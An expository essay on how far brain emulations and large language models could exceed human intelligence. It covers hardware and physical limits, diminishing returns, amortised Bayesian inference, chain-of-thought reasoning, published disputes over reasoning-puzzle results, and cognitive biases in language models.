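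The outside world would seem almost still to such a mind. A teacup takes 0.45 seconds to fall one metre. That would feel like an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times human speed, and like five days at a million times.

An emulated human mind would at first use the same shortcuts as a person. It is unclear how far it could exceed human ability by using those shortcuts on better hardware.

### Faster, more numerous or better

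*Superintelligence 5*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, explains the three ways he distinguishes in which a mind could surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice can't.

It isn't obvious that running a mind faster would ever make it think better. *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997) asks whether a human brain, or a dog's, would become a superintelligence if it ran fast enough. A dog with a thousand years to think would presumably not invent algebra. Humans may be different because, as Bostrom notes, anyone of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine with enough scrap paper. In principle, a person could therefore carry out a superintelligent program by hand.

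In practice this wouldn't help much. Someone running at a million times human speed, who followed one instruction per second of his own time, would follow a million per second of real time, about as many as a home computer of the 1980s. If the program needed 10¹⁵ operations for each second of its thinking, he would take 32 years to run one second of it. He would also need somebody to give him the program.

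Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines emulated people living in a simulated world. If its operators sped up the whole simulation, the inhabitants' thoughts and surroundings would speed up together. The inhabitants would not become more intelligent, and they would notice the change only if they could see outside, where everything would seem to slow down. If the operators sped up an agent but not its surroundings, it could think longer about each observation. Hutter expects it to make better decisions as a result, though perhaps only up to a point, since there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information. He also notes that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

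How much speed helps therefore depends on what a mind does with the extra time. A chess player usually finds better moves in an hour than in a minute. But in the bus experiment by Lieder and colleagues, people's estimates fell well short of the true value even when they lost nothing by thinking longer, so extra time alone may not correct such errors.

### Neurons and transistors

The case for large gains starts with the components. Most of these figures come from Bostrom's list of ten advantages, which AI Impacts reprints in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*.

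| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Peak rate of one element | about 200 times a second | about 2 billion times a second |
| Speed of internal signals | up to 120 metres a second | up to 300 million metres a second |
| Greatest width a signal can cross and return in 10 milliseconds | about 60 centimetres | over 1,000 kilometres |
| Number of elements | somewhat under 100 billion neurons | no limit until very high physical ones |
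| Working memory | four or five items | potentially far larger |
| Long-term memory | about a billion bits, on one estimate | about a hundred times as much in a cheap phone of 2014 |

Because neurons are slow, anything the brain does in under a second can involve no more than about a hundred sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, but many useful algorithms can't be split up that way. Faster nerve fibres also take up more space. In monkeys, the fastest carry signals about 400 times as fast as the slowest but occupy 40,000 times the volume per unit of length, according to BioNumbers' *Axon diameter and conduction velocity*. A brain with only fast fibres would have to be much larger, and its signals would then have further to travel.

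The first row suggests a speed-up of ten million, but an emulation would gain less, because a computer needs many operations to imitate one neuron. Much of the recent growth in computing power has also come from adding processors instead of making each one faster. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, explains the consequence with Amdahl's law. If $n$ processors can share a fraction $f$ of the work, they speed up the whole task by a factor of

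$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}$$

If 99% of a task can be divided among processors, even a million processors make it less than 100 times as fast. Sotala adds that the extra processors could still let a mind pursue more trains of thought at once and take more into account in each decision, much as a larger working memory would. This would improve the quality of its thinking, but someone would first have to find out how to connect the extra capacity to a copied brain.

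A faithful emulation of a brain would get tired and senile, even though the computer running it would not. This is a problem for Bostrom's thousand years of work, because at a million times human speed the emulation would live through 80 years in 42 minutes.

### How much computation a brain does

Estimates of the computation needed to run a mind vary widely, and the highest given here is 100 trillion times the lowest. The lower ones Sotala collects include 10¹¹ operations a second, from the roboticist Hans Moravec, and 10¹⁴, from Bostrom. Hutter cites a range of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, which researchers reached by counting neurons and synapses, simulating small parts of the brain, and comparing speech recognition programs with the part of the brain that processes sound. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a real-time emulation would need 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵.

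The estimates differ partly because they are of different things. Reproducing how a brain works may take far more computation than matching what it can do, just as a calculator can add without imitating an accountant's neurons. Joseph Carlsmith investigated how much computation would match the brain's abilities for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, consulting more than 30 experts and considering four methods. He thought that 10¹⁵ operations a second were more likely than not to be enough, given the right software.

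### Heat, mass and the speed of light

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing a bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat:

$$E_{\min} = k_B T \ln 2$$

Here $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit erased. A brain uses about 20 watts, and the same power would allow at most about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

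An arithmetic operation may erase many bits. If it erases 100, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, which is 70,000 times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. On the same assumption, an emulation would need at least the following power.

| Operations a second at human speed | Minimum power at human speed | Minimum power at a million times human speed |
|---|---|---|
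| 10¹⁵ | 0.0003 watts | 290 watts |
| 10¹⁸ | 0.3 watts | 290 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2.9 megawatts | 2.9 million megawatts |

The last figure is most of the world's electricity. But a brain runs on 20 watts, so an estimate of 10²⁵ must reflect how much computation a conventional computer needs to simulate the brain's details.

Present hardware uses far more energy than Landauer's minimum. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second and uses up to 700 watts. A million of them would have the raw capacity to run a mind that needs 10¹⁵ operations a second a million times as fast, but would use up to 700 megawatts, the output of a large power station. Landauer's bound applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory use less energy.

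A computer's mass also limits its speed. In 1962 Hans Bremermann calculated that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000 Seth Lloyd described a one-kilogram computer that converts all its mass to energy and performs 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its memory would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, so the design isn't practical. If the work needed to solve a problem doubled with each added item, even this computer could handle only about 119 more items than a machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second could in the same time.

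The speed of light is a more immediate constraint on a fast mind. The brain's fastest fibres carry a signal 15 centimetres in just over a thousandth of a second. At a million times human speed, the emulation would have to send the same signal in about a billionth of a second, during which light travels less than 40 centimetres. A million chips don't fit into that space. In a data centre 300 metres across, a signal between opposite ends would seem to the emulation to take a second, and in a computer the size of the Earth, nearly 12 hours.

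A mind can therefore be very large or very fast, but a very large one can't work as a single fast unit. Its parts would have to work separately for long periods and then exchange conclusions, as the members of an organisation do. Griffiths's third limit, slow communication between minds, would then also apply between the parts of one mind.

### Copies, shared memories and new senses

Sotala points out that a person needs two or three decades of growth and training before they can work productively, while a digital mind can be copied as quickly as its files can, if there is hardware to run the copy. Bostrom imagines a "copy clan" of identical programs with the same goal, which would avoid many of the conflicts in human organisations. A billion copies could also synchronise their databases regularly, so that each knew everything the others had learned in the past hour.

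According to Bostrom, the first emulations could not share memories like this, because swapping memories requires a standard format and brains don't have one. Genewein and colleagues write that a recording of someone else's experience may not be enough for learning to make decisions, since the observer may not know what caused the actions. *Superintelligence 5* notes that groups of people benefit from differences in knowledge and approach. Identical copies would have no such differences at first, and they would have the same blind spots, as copies of KataGo do.

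Copying might solve the problem of tiredness. Sotala describes a proposal to save an emulation while it is rested and motivated, delete it when it tires, and start again from the saved copy. But the new copy would not know what its predecessor had learned since the save, except what the predecessor had written down. A thousand years of work done this way would pass through many copies, each dependent on notes for much of what earlier copies had learned. Editing out the neural effects of fatigue would avoid this, but it requires a much better understanding of the brain.

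Other edits could add abilities. Programming feels harder than seeing because people have dedicated brain machinery for vision but have to program using general-purpose thinking. Sotala discusses a "codic cortex", a sense for computer code. People see a blue object as blue in both yellow and red light, and a mind with this sense might see just as directly that two differently written programs do the same thing.

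Bostrom wrote in Edge's *What Will Change Everything?* (2009) that better architectures and learning algorithms may be more important than processing power and memory. In Sotala's example from ordinary software, performance on one production-planning problem improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with better hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. An emulation that improved itself by changing its algorithms would also think less and less like a human.

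A brain emulation might struggle to find useful edits to itself, because the brain evolved and has no design documentation. It could try changes on thousands of copies and keep those that worked, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, though some harmful effects might appear only after years of subjective time.

### Diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growing resources would keep producing large gains in intelligence. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that self-improving AI would quickly become far more intelligent than people. One reason is that good ideas become harder to find once researchers have used up the easy ones. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought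 only roughly linear improvement in areas such as chess, Go and weather forecasting.

In a discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter claims that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He blames organisation, since the scientists in a field can read and absorb only so many papers. Another blames the lack of easy discoveries. He had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and each experiment he could publish was much more complicated than the last. Minds that share memories might recover much of the lost productivity if the first commenter is right, but they would face the same hard experiments as everyone else if the second is.

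The reply to Thorstad is that diminishing returns slow growth but don't place a ceiling near human ability. A "linear" gain may also be large, depending on the scale. Suppose each doubling of computing power adds 50 points to a chess program's rating. A million-fold increase is about 20 doublings, which would add 1,000 points, and the original program could then expect to score about 0.3% against the improved one. This reply works best for contests. In weather forecasting, a linear gain may be just a few more days of useful forecasts.

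Hutter considers whether people are already close to the upper bound on intelligence, in which case machines with enormous computing power would be only somewhat more intelligent than people. He doubts this but can't rule it out. He sees no good argument that humans are near even the biological limit.

### What a narrow channel is good for

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, thinks that people's limited ability to communicate is partly a strength. People can think much faster than they can communicate, and he measures this gap with an embodiment factor, the ratio of internal processing to input and output. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour has a throughput of only about 10 bits a second, although the senses take in about a billion. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a throughput of 10 bits gives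 a ratio of 10¹⁴. A computer that performs 10¹² operations a second and sends a billion bits has a ratio of 1,000.

Lawrence argues that this bottleneck forces people to build deep models of the world and of each other, because they can't transmit everything they know. A machine that can exchange raw data needs such models less and may never learn to form them, or may form very different ones. A wider channel could therefore make a machine less capable in some respects.

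A neuroscientist quoted in The New York Times (2024) objects that the figure of 10 bits leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand or walk, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he finds the estimate convincing for conscious tasks, which are the ones Lawrence's argument depends on.

Genewein and colleagues reply that models trained on human data seem able to reason with human abstractions to some degree, though the researchers aren't sure this is enough. An emulation would have human abstractions from the start. It would also communicate with people through an even narrower channel, relative to its own speed. If a person conveys 10 bits a second, an emulation running a million times as fast would receive one bit about every 28 hours of its own time. If Lawrence is right, the narrower channel should make it rely on abstraction even more than people do.

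### Waiting for the world

According to *Superintelligence 6*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks faster thought wouldn't speed up progress very much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. A medical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however fast the researchers think. To researchers thinking at a million times human speed, the wait would feel like five million years.

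Amdahl's law applies to research as well. If thinking takes 90% of a project's time and experiments take 10%, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only ten times as fast. If thinking takes half the time, the project can become at most twice as fast.

Slow results also delay learning, and faster thought wouldn't shorten the wait for them. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a comparison of professions by psychologist James Shanteau, in which weather forecasters and chess masters perform well and parole officers and stockbrokers perform badly. One reason is that forecasters repeat similar predictions and soon find out whether they were right, whereas it takes years to find out which parolees reoffend.

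A faster thinker can partly make up for slow experiments by choosing them more carefully, running many at once, and learning more from each result. Simulation can replace some experiments, and pure mathematics needs none. These remedies help least when each experiment depends on the result of the last, or when nobody knows enough to simulate the process.

Some things also remain unpredictable after any amount of thought. Sotala describes an argument, which he attributes to Lawrence among others, that small measurement errors grow over time, so predicting further ahead can require exponentially more data. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a million times as precise would extend the forecast by only 40 days. Sotala replies that limits on prediction don't imply that humans are close to them, and that an extra 40 days of accurate forecasts would be extremely valuable.

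### Which human limits would remain

Better hardware would remove some human limits, ease others and leave several unchanged.

| Human limit | Effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Slow neurons and nerve fibres | Removed | Electronic parts are millions of times as fast |
| Size of the skull | Removed | Designers can add hardware, though distance then causes delays |
| Dependence on one ageing body | Removed | Software can move to a new machine or restart from a backup |
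| Small working memory | Eased | More memory is available, but a copied brain may need redesigning to use it |
| Tiredness and mental ageing | Eased | Restarting loses recent learning, and editing requires knowledge of the brain |
| Slow transfer of knowledge | Eased | Copies start with everything the original knew, but emulations can't easily merge what they learn later |
| Little data about new situations | Eased | More sensors and copies collect more, but some events are rare |
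| Exponentially hard problems | Unchanged in kind | Far more computation still handles only slightly larger problems |
| Experiments that take years | Unchanged | The outside world doesn't speed up |
| Errors already present in human thinking | Unchanged at first | A faithful copy reproduces them |

The unchanged limits wouldn't keep such a mind near human ability on tasks that need only thought. Genewein and colleagues require a superintelligence to outperform groups of tens of thousands of experts who work on a problem for ten years, and to take perhaps a tenth of the time. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work. At a million times human speed, one emulation could do that much work in 73 days. But to match the experts, it would also have to master every specialism they had between them, and remember 200,000 years of work with a memory that evolved for a human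 lifetime.

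## Large language models: learned approximations and their limits

A large language model is a neural network trained on much of what people have written. It learns to predict the next token of a text, and most of its abilities start from that task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) suggests viewing this training as an approximation to universal compression under limited resources. On that view, language models are distantly related to AIXI.

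### Paying for inference in advance

Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin, tosses it twice and gets two heads. Bayesian inference uses those tosses to calculate how likely the coin is to be of each kind, which gives an 89% chance of a third head. A network can learn to predict the same figure by training on millions of sequences from the box. About 89% of the sequences that begin with two heads continue with a third, so the network's average error is lowest when it predicts 89%.

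Training minimises the average log loss:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu \sum_{x} \nu(x) \sum_{t=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})}$$

Here $\nu$ is a source of sequences (such as one kind of coin), $w_\nu$ is its share of the training data, and $\nu(x)$ is the probability that it produces the sequence $x$ of $n$ symbols. The network gives probability $\pi_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ to the symbol that actually comes next. A probability of 1/2 adds one bit to the total, and a probability of 1/8 adds three. A compression program using the network's predictions could shrink the sequence to this total length.

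The predictor with the lowest possible loss is the Bayesian mixture of all the sources, weighted by their shares $w_\nu$. If the sources were all possible programs and each extra bit of length halved a program's weight, this mixture would be Solomonoff induction. A network trained to approximate the mixture performs what researchers call amortised inference, because training does most of the computation once and every later prediction reuses it. The network's weights stay fixed in use, but its predictions still adapt to the preceding text, so it can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt.

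*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* describes a similar saving for universal search (also called Levin search), where the time doubles with each extra bit of the solution's length. A learner that notices the same pieces of code in many past solutions can give each piece a short name, which shortens every program that uses it. If this shortened a one-second program from 60 bits to 20, the search would take at most 12 days instead of 37 billion years.

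### Training on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks on the sources that Solomonoff's theory calls for. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and kept at most 256 symbols of output. They trained five types of network in three sizes, including transformers, the type behind most language models, and LSTMs, an older type that reads one symbol at a time. For comparison, they trained networks on two easier kinds of data.

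| Training data | Standard of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences from random context trees | Context tree weighting, which gives the exact Bayesian answer | The largest transformers and LSTMs matched it |
| 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings | The correct answers | Larger networks did better, and the largest transformer did best |
| Output of random programs | A loose bound calculated from the program behind each sequence | Every network beat the bound |

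Only the first row compares the networks with an ideal predictor, and its context trees are the same limited models that MC-AIXI-CTW uses. Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for the last row. Grau-Moya and colleagues also tested whether training networks only on random programs teaches them anything of wider use. This training made transformers slightly better at the algorithmic tasks, which is modest evidence that it does.

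A neural network can match an algorithm's answers without learning the algorithm. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026) tested transformers and LSTMs on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the training length. The transformers failed and the LSTMs did fairly well, whereas context tree weighting works at any length. Genewein and colleagues think the transformers probably failed because their training had not included position labels that high.

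A random program could in principle print the works of Shakespeare, but researchers would never draw such a program in practice. Human-written text has the advantage of covering things people care about, and models may learn surprisingly general patterns from it. The 2026 review describes a test of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model that DeepMind trained on text. Used as a compressor, Chinchilla shrank image data to 48% of its original size, compared with 61.7% for PNG, and audio to 21%, compared with 30.3% for FLAC.

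That comparison leaves out the size of the model, which takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while the test data took up only one gigabyte. *Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) reports that large models compress worse than standard algorithms once their own size is counted. A program that long would have almost no weight in Solomonoff's mixture. Its size is justified only because people can use it on far more than one gigabyte of data.

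### Good on average, bad in rare cases

The argument that training leads to Bayesian prediction rests on two uncertain assumptions, that the network can represent the ideal mixture and that training finds it. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw et al. (2026) devised a training objective that favours simple solutions. They confirmed on one algorithmic task that the objective selects a simple solution that generalises well, but standard training methods starting from random weights failed to find it. The 2026 review also cites tests in which leading language models violated a condition that every Bayesian predictor must meet on certain kinds of data.

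Even a small gap between the network and the ideal mixture can matter a great deal for rare tasks. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a predictor $\rho$ whose total loss is at most $\eta$ bits above the minimum. For a source $\mu$ that makes up a share $w_\mu$ of the training data, they prove that its total squared error is at most

$$S(\mu,\rho) \le 1.1\left(\log_2 \frac{1}{w_\mu} + \frac{\eta}{w_\mu}\right)$$

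with the constant rounded. The first term is the price of identifying the source, which the ideal mixture pays too. The second comes from the approximation.

Suppose one text in a million is in a notation that nothing else resembles, and $\eta$ is a hundredth of a bit. The first term is then about 20 and the second is 10,000. A network could recognise the notation and then guess at random between two symbols 10,000 times in a row, for a total squared error of 5,000. Because such texts are rare, this would raise its average loss by no more than a hundredth of a bit.

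Li and Teng prove that the extra error, averaged over the training mix, is only on the order of $\eta$. A model can therefore score very well on common tasks and still fail at an unusual one, and its average loss is not enough to identify which one. Making the obscure notation a thousand times as common in training would cut the second term from 10,000 to 10, which is a reason to add artificial data for rare but important tasks. If the notation never occurs in training, the theory guarantees nothing, and in theory no prompt can fully make up for the gap.

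### One pass and many

A transformer produces each token by passing its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layer below, so a model with 100 layers can do about 100 sequential steps per token. The number of steps per token is the same for easy and hard questions.

Some long calculations fit into few layers. Finding out whether a row of 1,000 bits contains an odd number of 1s takes 1,000 steps when going bit by bit, but only ten rounds when combining neighbouring bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Grau-Moya and colleagues cite a proof that transformers can use shortcuts like this to imitate any machine with a fixed number of internal states. No such shortcut is known for programs in general, so predicting the output of a program that runs for 1,000 steps might take 1,000 layers.

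A model can get around the limit on sequential steps in a single pass by writing down intermediate results, a technique called chain of thought. Each written token becomes input to the next pass. If a model with 100 layers writes 1,000 tokens, its layers run 1,000 times, allowing up to 100,000 steps in sequence. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that an idealised transformer that may write a polynomial number of tokens can decide every problem in P, while a single pass is probably limited to a much smaller class. Their proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

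A language model's written reasoning steps may not describe what the network computes, even though they look like human working. Researchers discovered in 2022 that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers, and since OpenAI's o1 in 2024 companies have trained models to do this by default. A researcher interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) agrees that this raises accuracy, but says the text isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside the model and much of it can be deleted without harm. Armstrong's worry about heuristics that nobody recognises therefore applies even to a model that explains itself in plain English.

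### An argument from counting operations

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) argues that language models and agents built on them can't correctly carry out, or even check, tasks above a certain complexity. Sikka and Sikka estimate that a model performs roughly $N^2 \cdot d$ operations, where $N$ is the number of tokens in the prompt and $d$ is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. According to their theorem, a model will "unavoidably hallucinate" if its prompt contains a task of size $n < N$ that takes on the order of $n^3$ steps or more.

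Their own measurement is evidence against this. A small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt they gave it, while a task of size 16 that takes 16³ steps needs only 4,096. A shortage of operations therefore can't be why the model fails at such a task, though it may still perform the wrong ones. The theorem they rely on, by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, establishes that some problems need more time than others as inputs grow without limit, but not that any particular task is too big for a particular model.

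Their examples have similar problems. One is listing every string of k tokens, which takes exponentially many steps, but a model writing the list would run another pass for each token. They also say that a model can't correctly count the strings, although with n tokens to choose from the answer is n to the power of k. Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they say requires comparing it with about 10¹⁷ others. This assumes the checker uses no bounds or heuristics, but researchers used bounds to prove that the Swedish tour was the shortest.

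Sikka and Sikka briefly consider reasoning models and doubt that written steps help. One of their reasons is that each step still has the same limited complexity, but this overlooks that many limited steps can add up to a long computation. Their better reason is that some tasks require far more tokens than a model can realistically generate, such as a task with 2⁵⁰ steps that the model has to write down one by one.

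Agents, however, don't have to write down each step. To multiply two large tables of numbers, an agent can write a few lines of code and let an ordinary processor do the multiplications. It still has to choose the right program and notice if the output looks wrong, as an engineer does. Sikka and Sikka mention such composite systems as a way to reduce the problem. The part of their bound that still holds applies to a model working without tools. Tasks that take 2⁵⁰⁰ steps remain out of reach even with tools, as they do for people and every other computer.

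### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, tested how far written reasoning extends a model's abilities. The researchers used four puzzles that they could enlarge by adding disks, checkers, blocks or river-crossing passengers. They compared models that reason in writing, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that don't, such as DeepSeek's V3. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones.

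In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and the shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which one of its authors says Claude Opus mostly wrote, makes three objections to that paper. The models could not print the longest solutions and showed some awareness of this. The scoring counted some puzzles as failures even though they had no solution. For example, six pairs of passengers can't cross the river under the puzzle's rules in a boat that holds three. The number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since the Tower of Hanoi needs many moves but each follows from a simple rule. When the critics asked for a program that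 prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote one, but this is a weak test of planning because textbooks contain that program.

The second objection is decisive for the puzzles it concerns, but the first explains only part of the collapse. At ten tokens a move, the solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the models could use, yet they were already failing at that size. Occasional errors could explain this without the models having reached any new limit. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve seven disks 88% of the time, ten disks 36% and twelve disks 2%.

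In the river-crossing puzzles, the models often made an illegal move within the first few moves, even when the solution was short, so slips don't explain these failures. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that such puzzles may be scarce on the web, which would fit Li and Teng's account of rare tasks.

These were models from early 2025, and their successors can complete much longer jobs. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that in 2026 took under two weeks to translate Bun, a software project of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another. Compilers and tests reveal many mistakes in code, whereas the puzzle models had to get every move right without feedback, so the translation doesn't directly answer the puzzle results. The same report still lists very long contexts, robust planning and learning continually from experience as weaknesses of current models.

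### Can a machine learn human behaviour from data?

Iris van Rooij, who proposed the tractable cognition thesis, published a theorem with colleagues in 2024 that would rule out creating human-like AI by learning alone. They imagine an engineer under ideal conditions, who can draw error-free examples of situations paired with human-like behaviour and use any learning method. The engineer has to produce, in a feasible amount of time, a program of limited size that chooses suitable behaviour slightly more often than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that this problem is intractable, given a standard assumption of complexity theory. They conclude that systems built this way in the near future can at best be poor imitations of human cognition.

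Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) that the proof isn't about human behaviour. The informal argument concerns the human distribution of situations and behaviours, but the formal proof allows any distribution that a program can sample from in polynomial time.

For example, random messages can be paired with the first bit of their encryption under a secret key. A short program produces these pairs quickly, but if the cipher is good, no feasible learner can predict the bit better than chance. A method that had to learn every distribution that a short, fast program can generate would therefore have to break ciphers, while a method that learns only human behaviour might not have to. The theorem is therefore a worst-case result, like the hardness of 3-SAT.

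To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" mathematically and account for the learning system's inductive biases. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning will succeed. Van Rooij could also point out that the cipher is easy to run but impossible to learn, so even though brains produce human behaviour efficiently, a machine may not be able to learn it efficiently from examples. Experiments are needed to find out how much of it machines can learn, and language models already do far better than chance in a wide range of situations.

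### Which mistakes are human

Griffiths attributed many human shortcuts to limited data and computation. Language models train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and can process several books in seconds. If human biases came only from those limits, one would expect models to have fewer of them.

But a model can also acquire biases by copying people. It learns to predict what they write, and people who have just seen a high number write down high estimates, so the best possible prediction of their text includes the bias. More computation wouldn't remove it, since even Solomonoff induction would reproduce the bias when continuing such a text.

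One can tell the two causes apart by varying the amount of thinking, as Lieder and colleagues did with their bus passengers. In a study of anchoring posted in 2024, Jiaxu Lou and Yifan Sun added biased hints to questions and found that the models' answers were highly sensitive to them. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to ignore the hint, wasn't enough to remove the effect. If the models had anchored because they stopped adjusting too soon, extra steps should have helped, so the result suggests copying. The evidence is weak because written steps may not reflect how a model reaches its estimate.

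Companies can also introduce biases when they turn a text predictor into an assistant. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared several models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than the people did. In a second experiment, with 474 people, most models, but not the people, also leaned towards answering "no", so the models' advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question. The researchers compared models before and after the final stage of training and concluded that this stage was the likely source of both biases.

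Some language model failures look like the result of a small working memory. In the n-back task, letters appear one at a time, and the player has to say whether each matches the one n places earlier. Dongyu Gong and colleagues found that an early version of ChatGPT got worse as n increased, as people do. But people forget the earlier letters, while ChatGPT still had all of them in its input. It must have had trouble picking out the right letter, which more storage wouldn't fix.

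Other errors have no obvious human counterpart. Tom McCoy, Griffiths and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. The procedure is the same in both cases, and a careful person with a pencil would get both right. The gap arises because training on prediction favours probable text, even when the correct answer is improbable. By reasoning in writing before it answered, OpenAI's o1 did much better, but it still made more mistakes on unlikely sentences.

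Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a failure that matters more for research. In simulated chemistry work, AI agents often ignored the results of their own experiments, much as people cling to refuted ideas. A good Bayesian predictor would revise its beliefs after every result, so these agents fall short of what the theory of amortised inference describes. Science News points out that training a model to give the right answer to one such problem wouldn't teach it to take in new evidence on the next.
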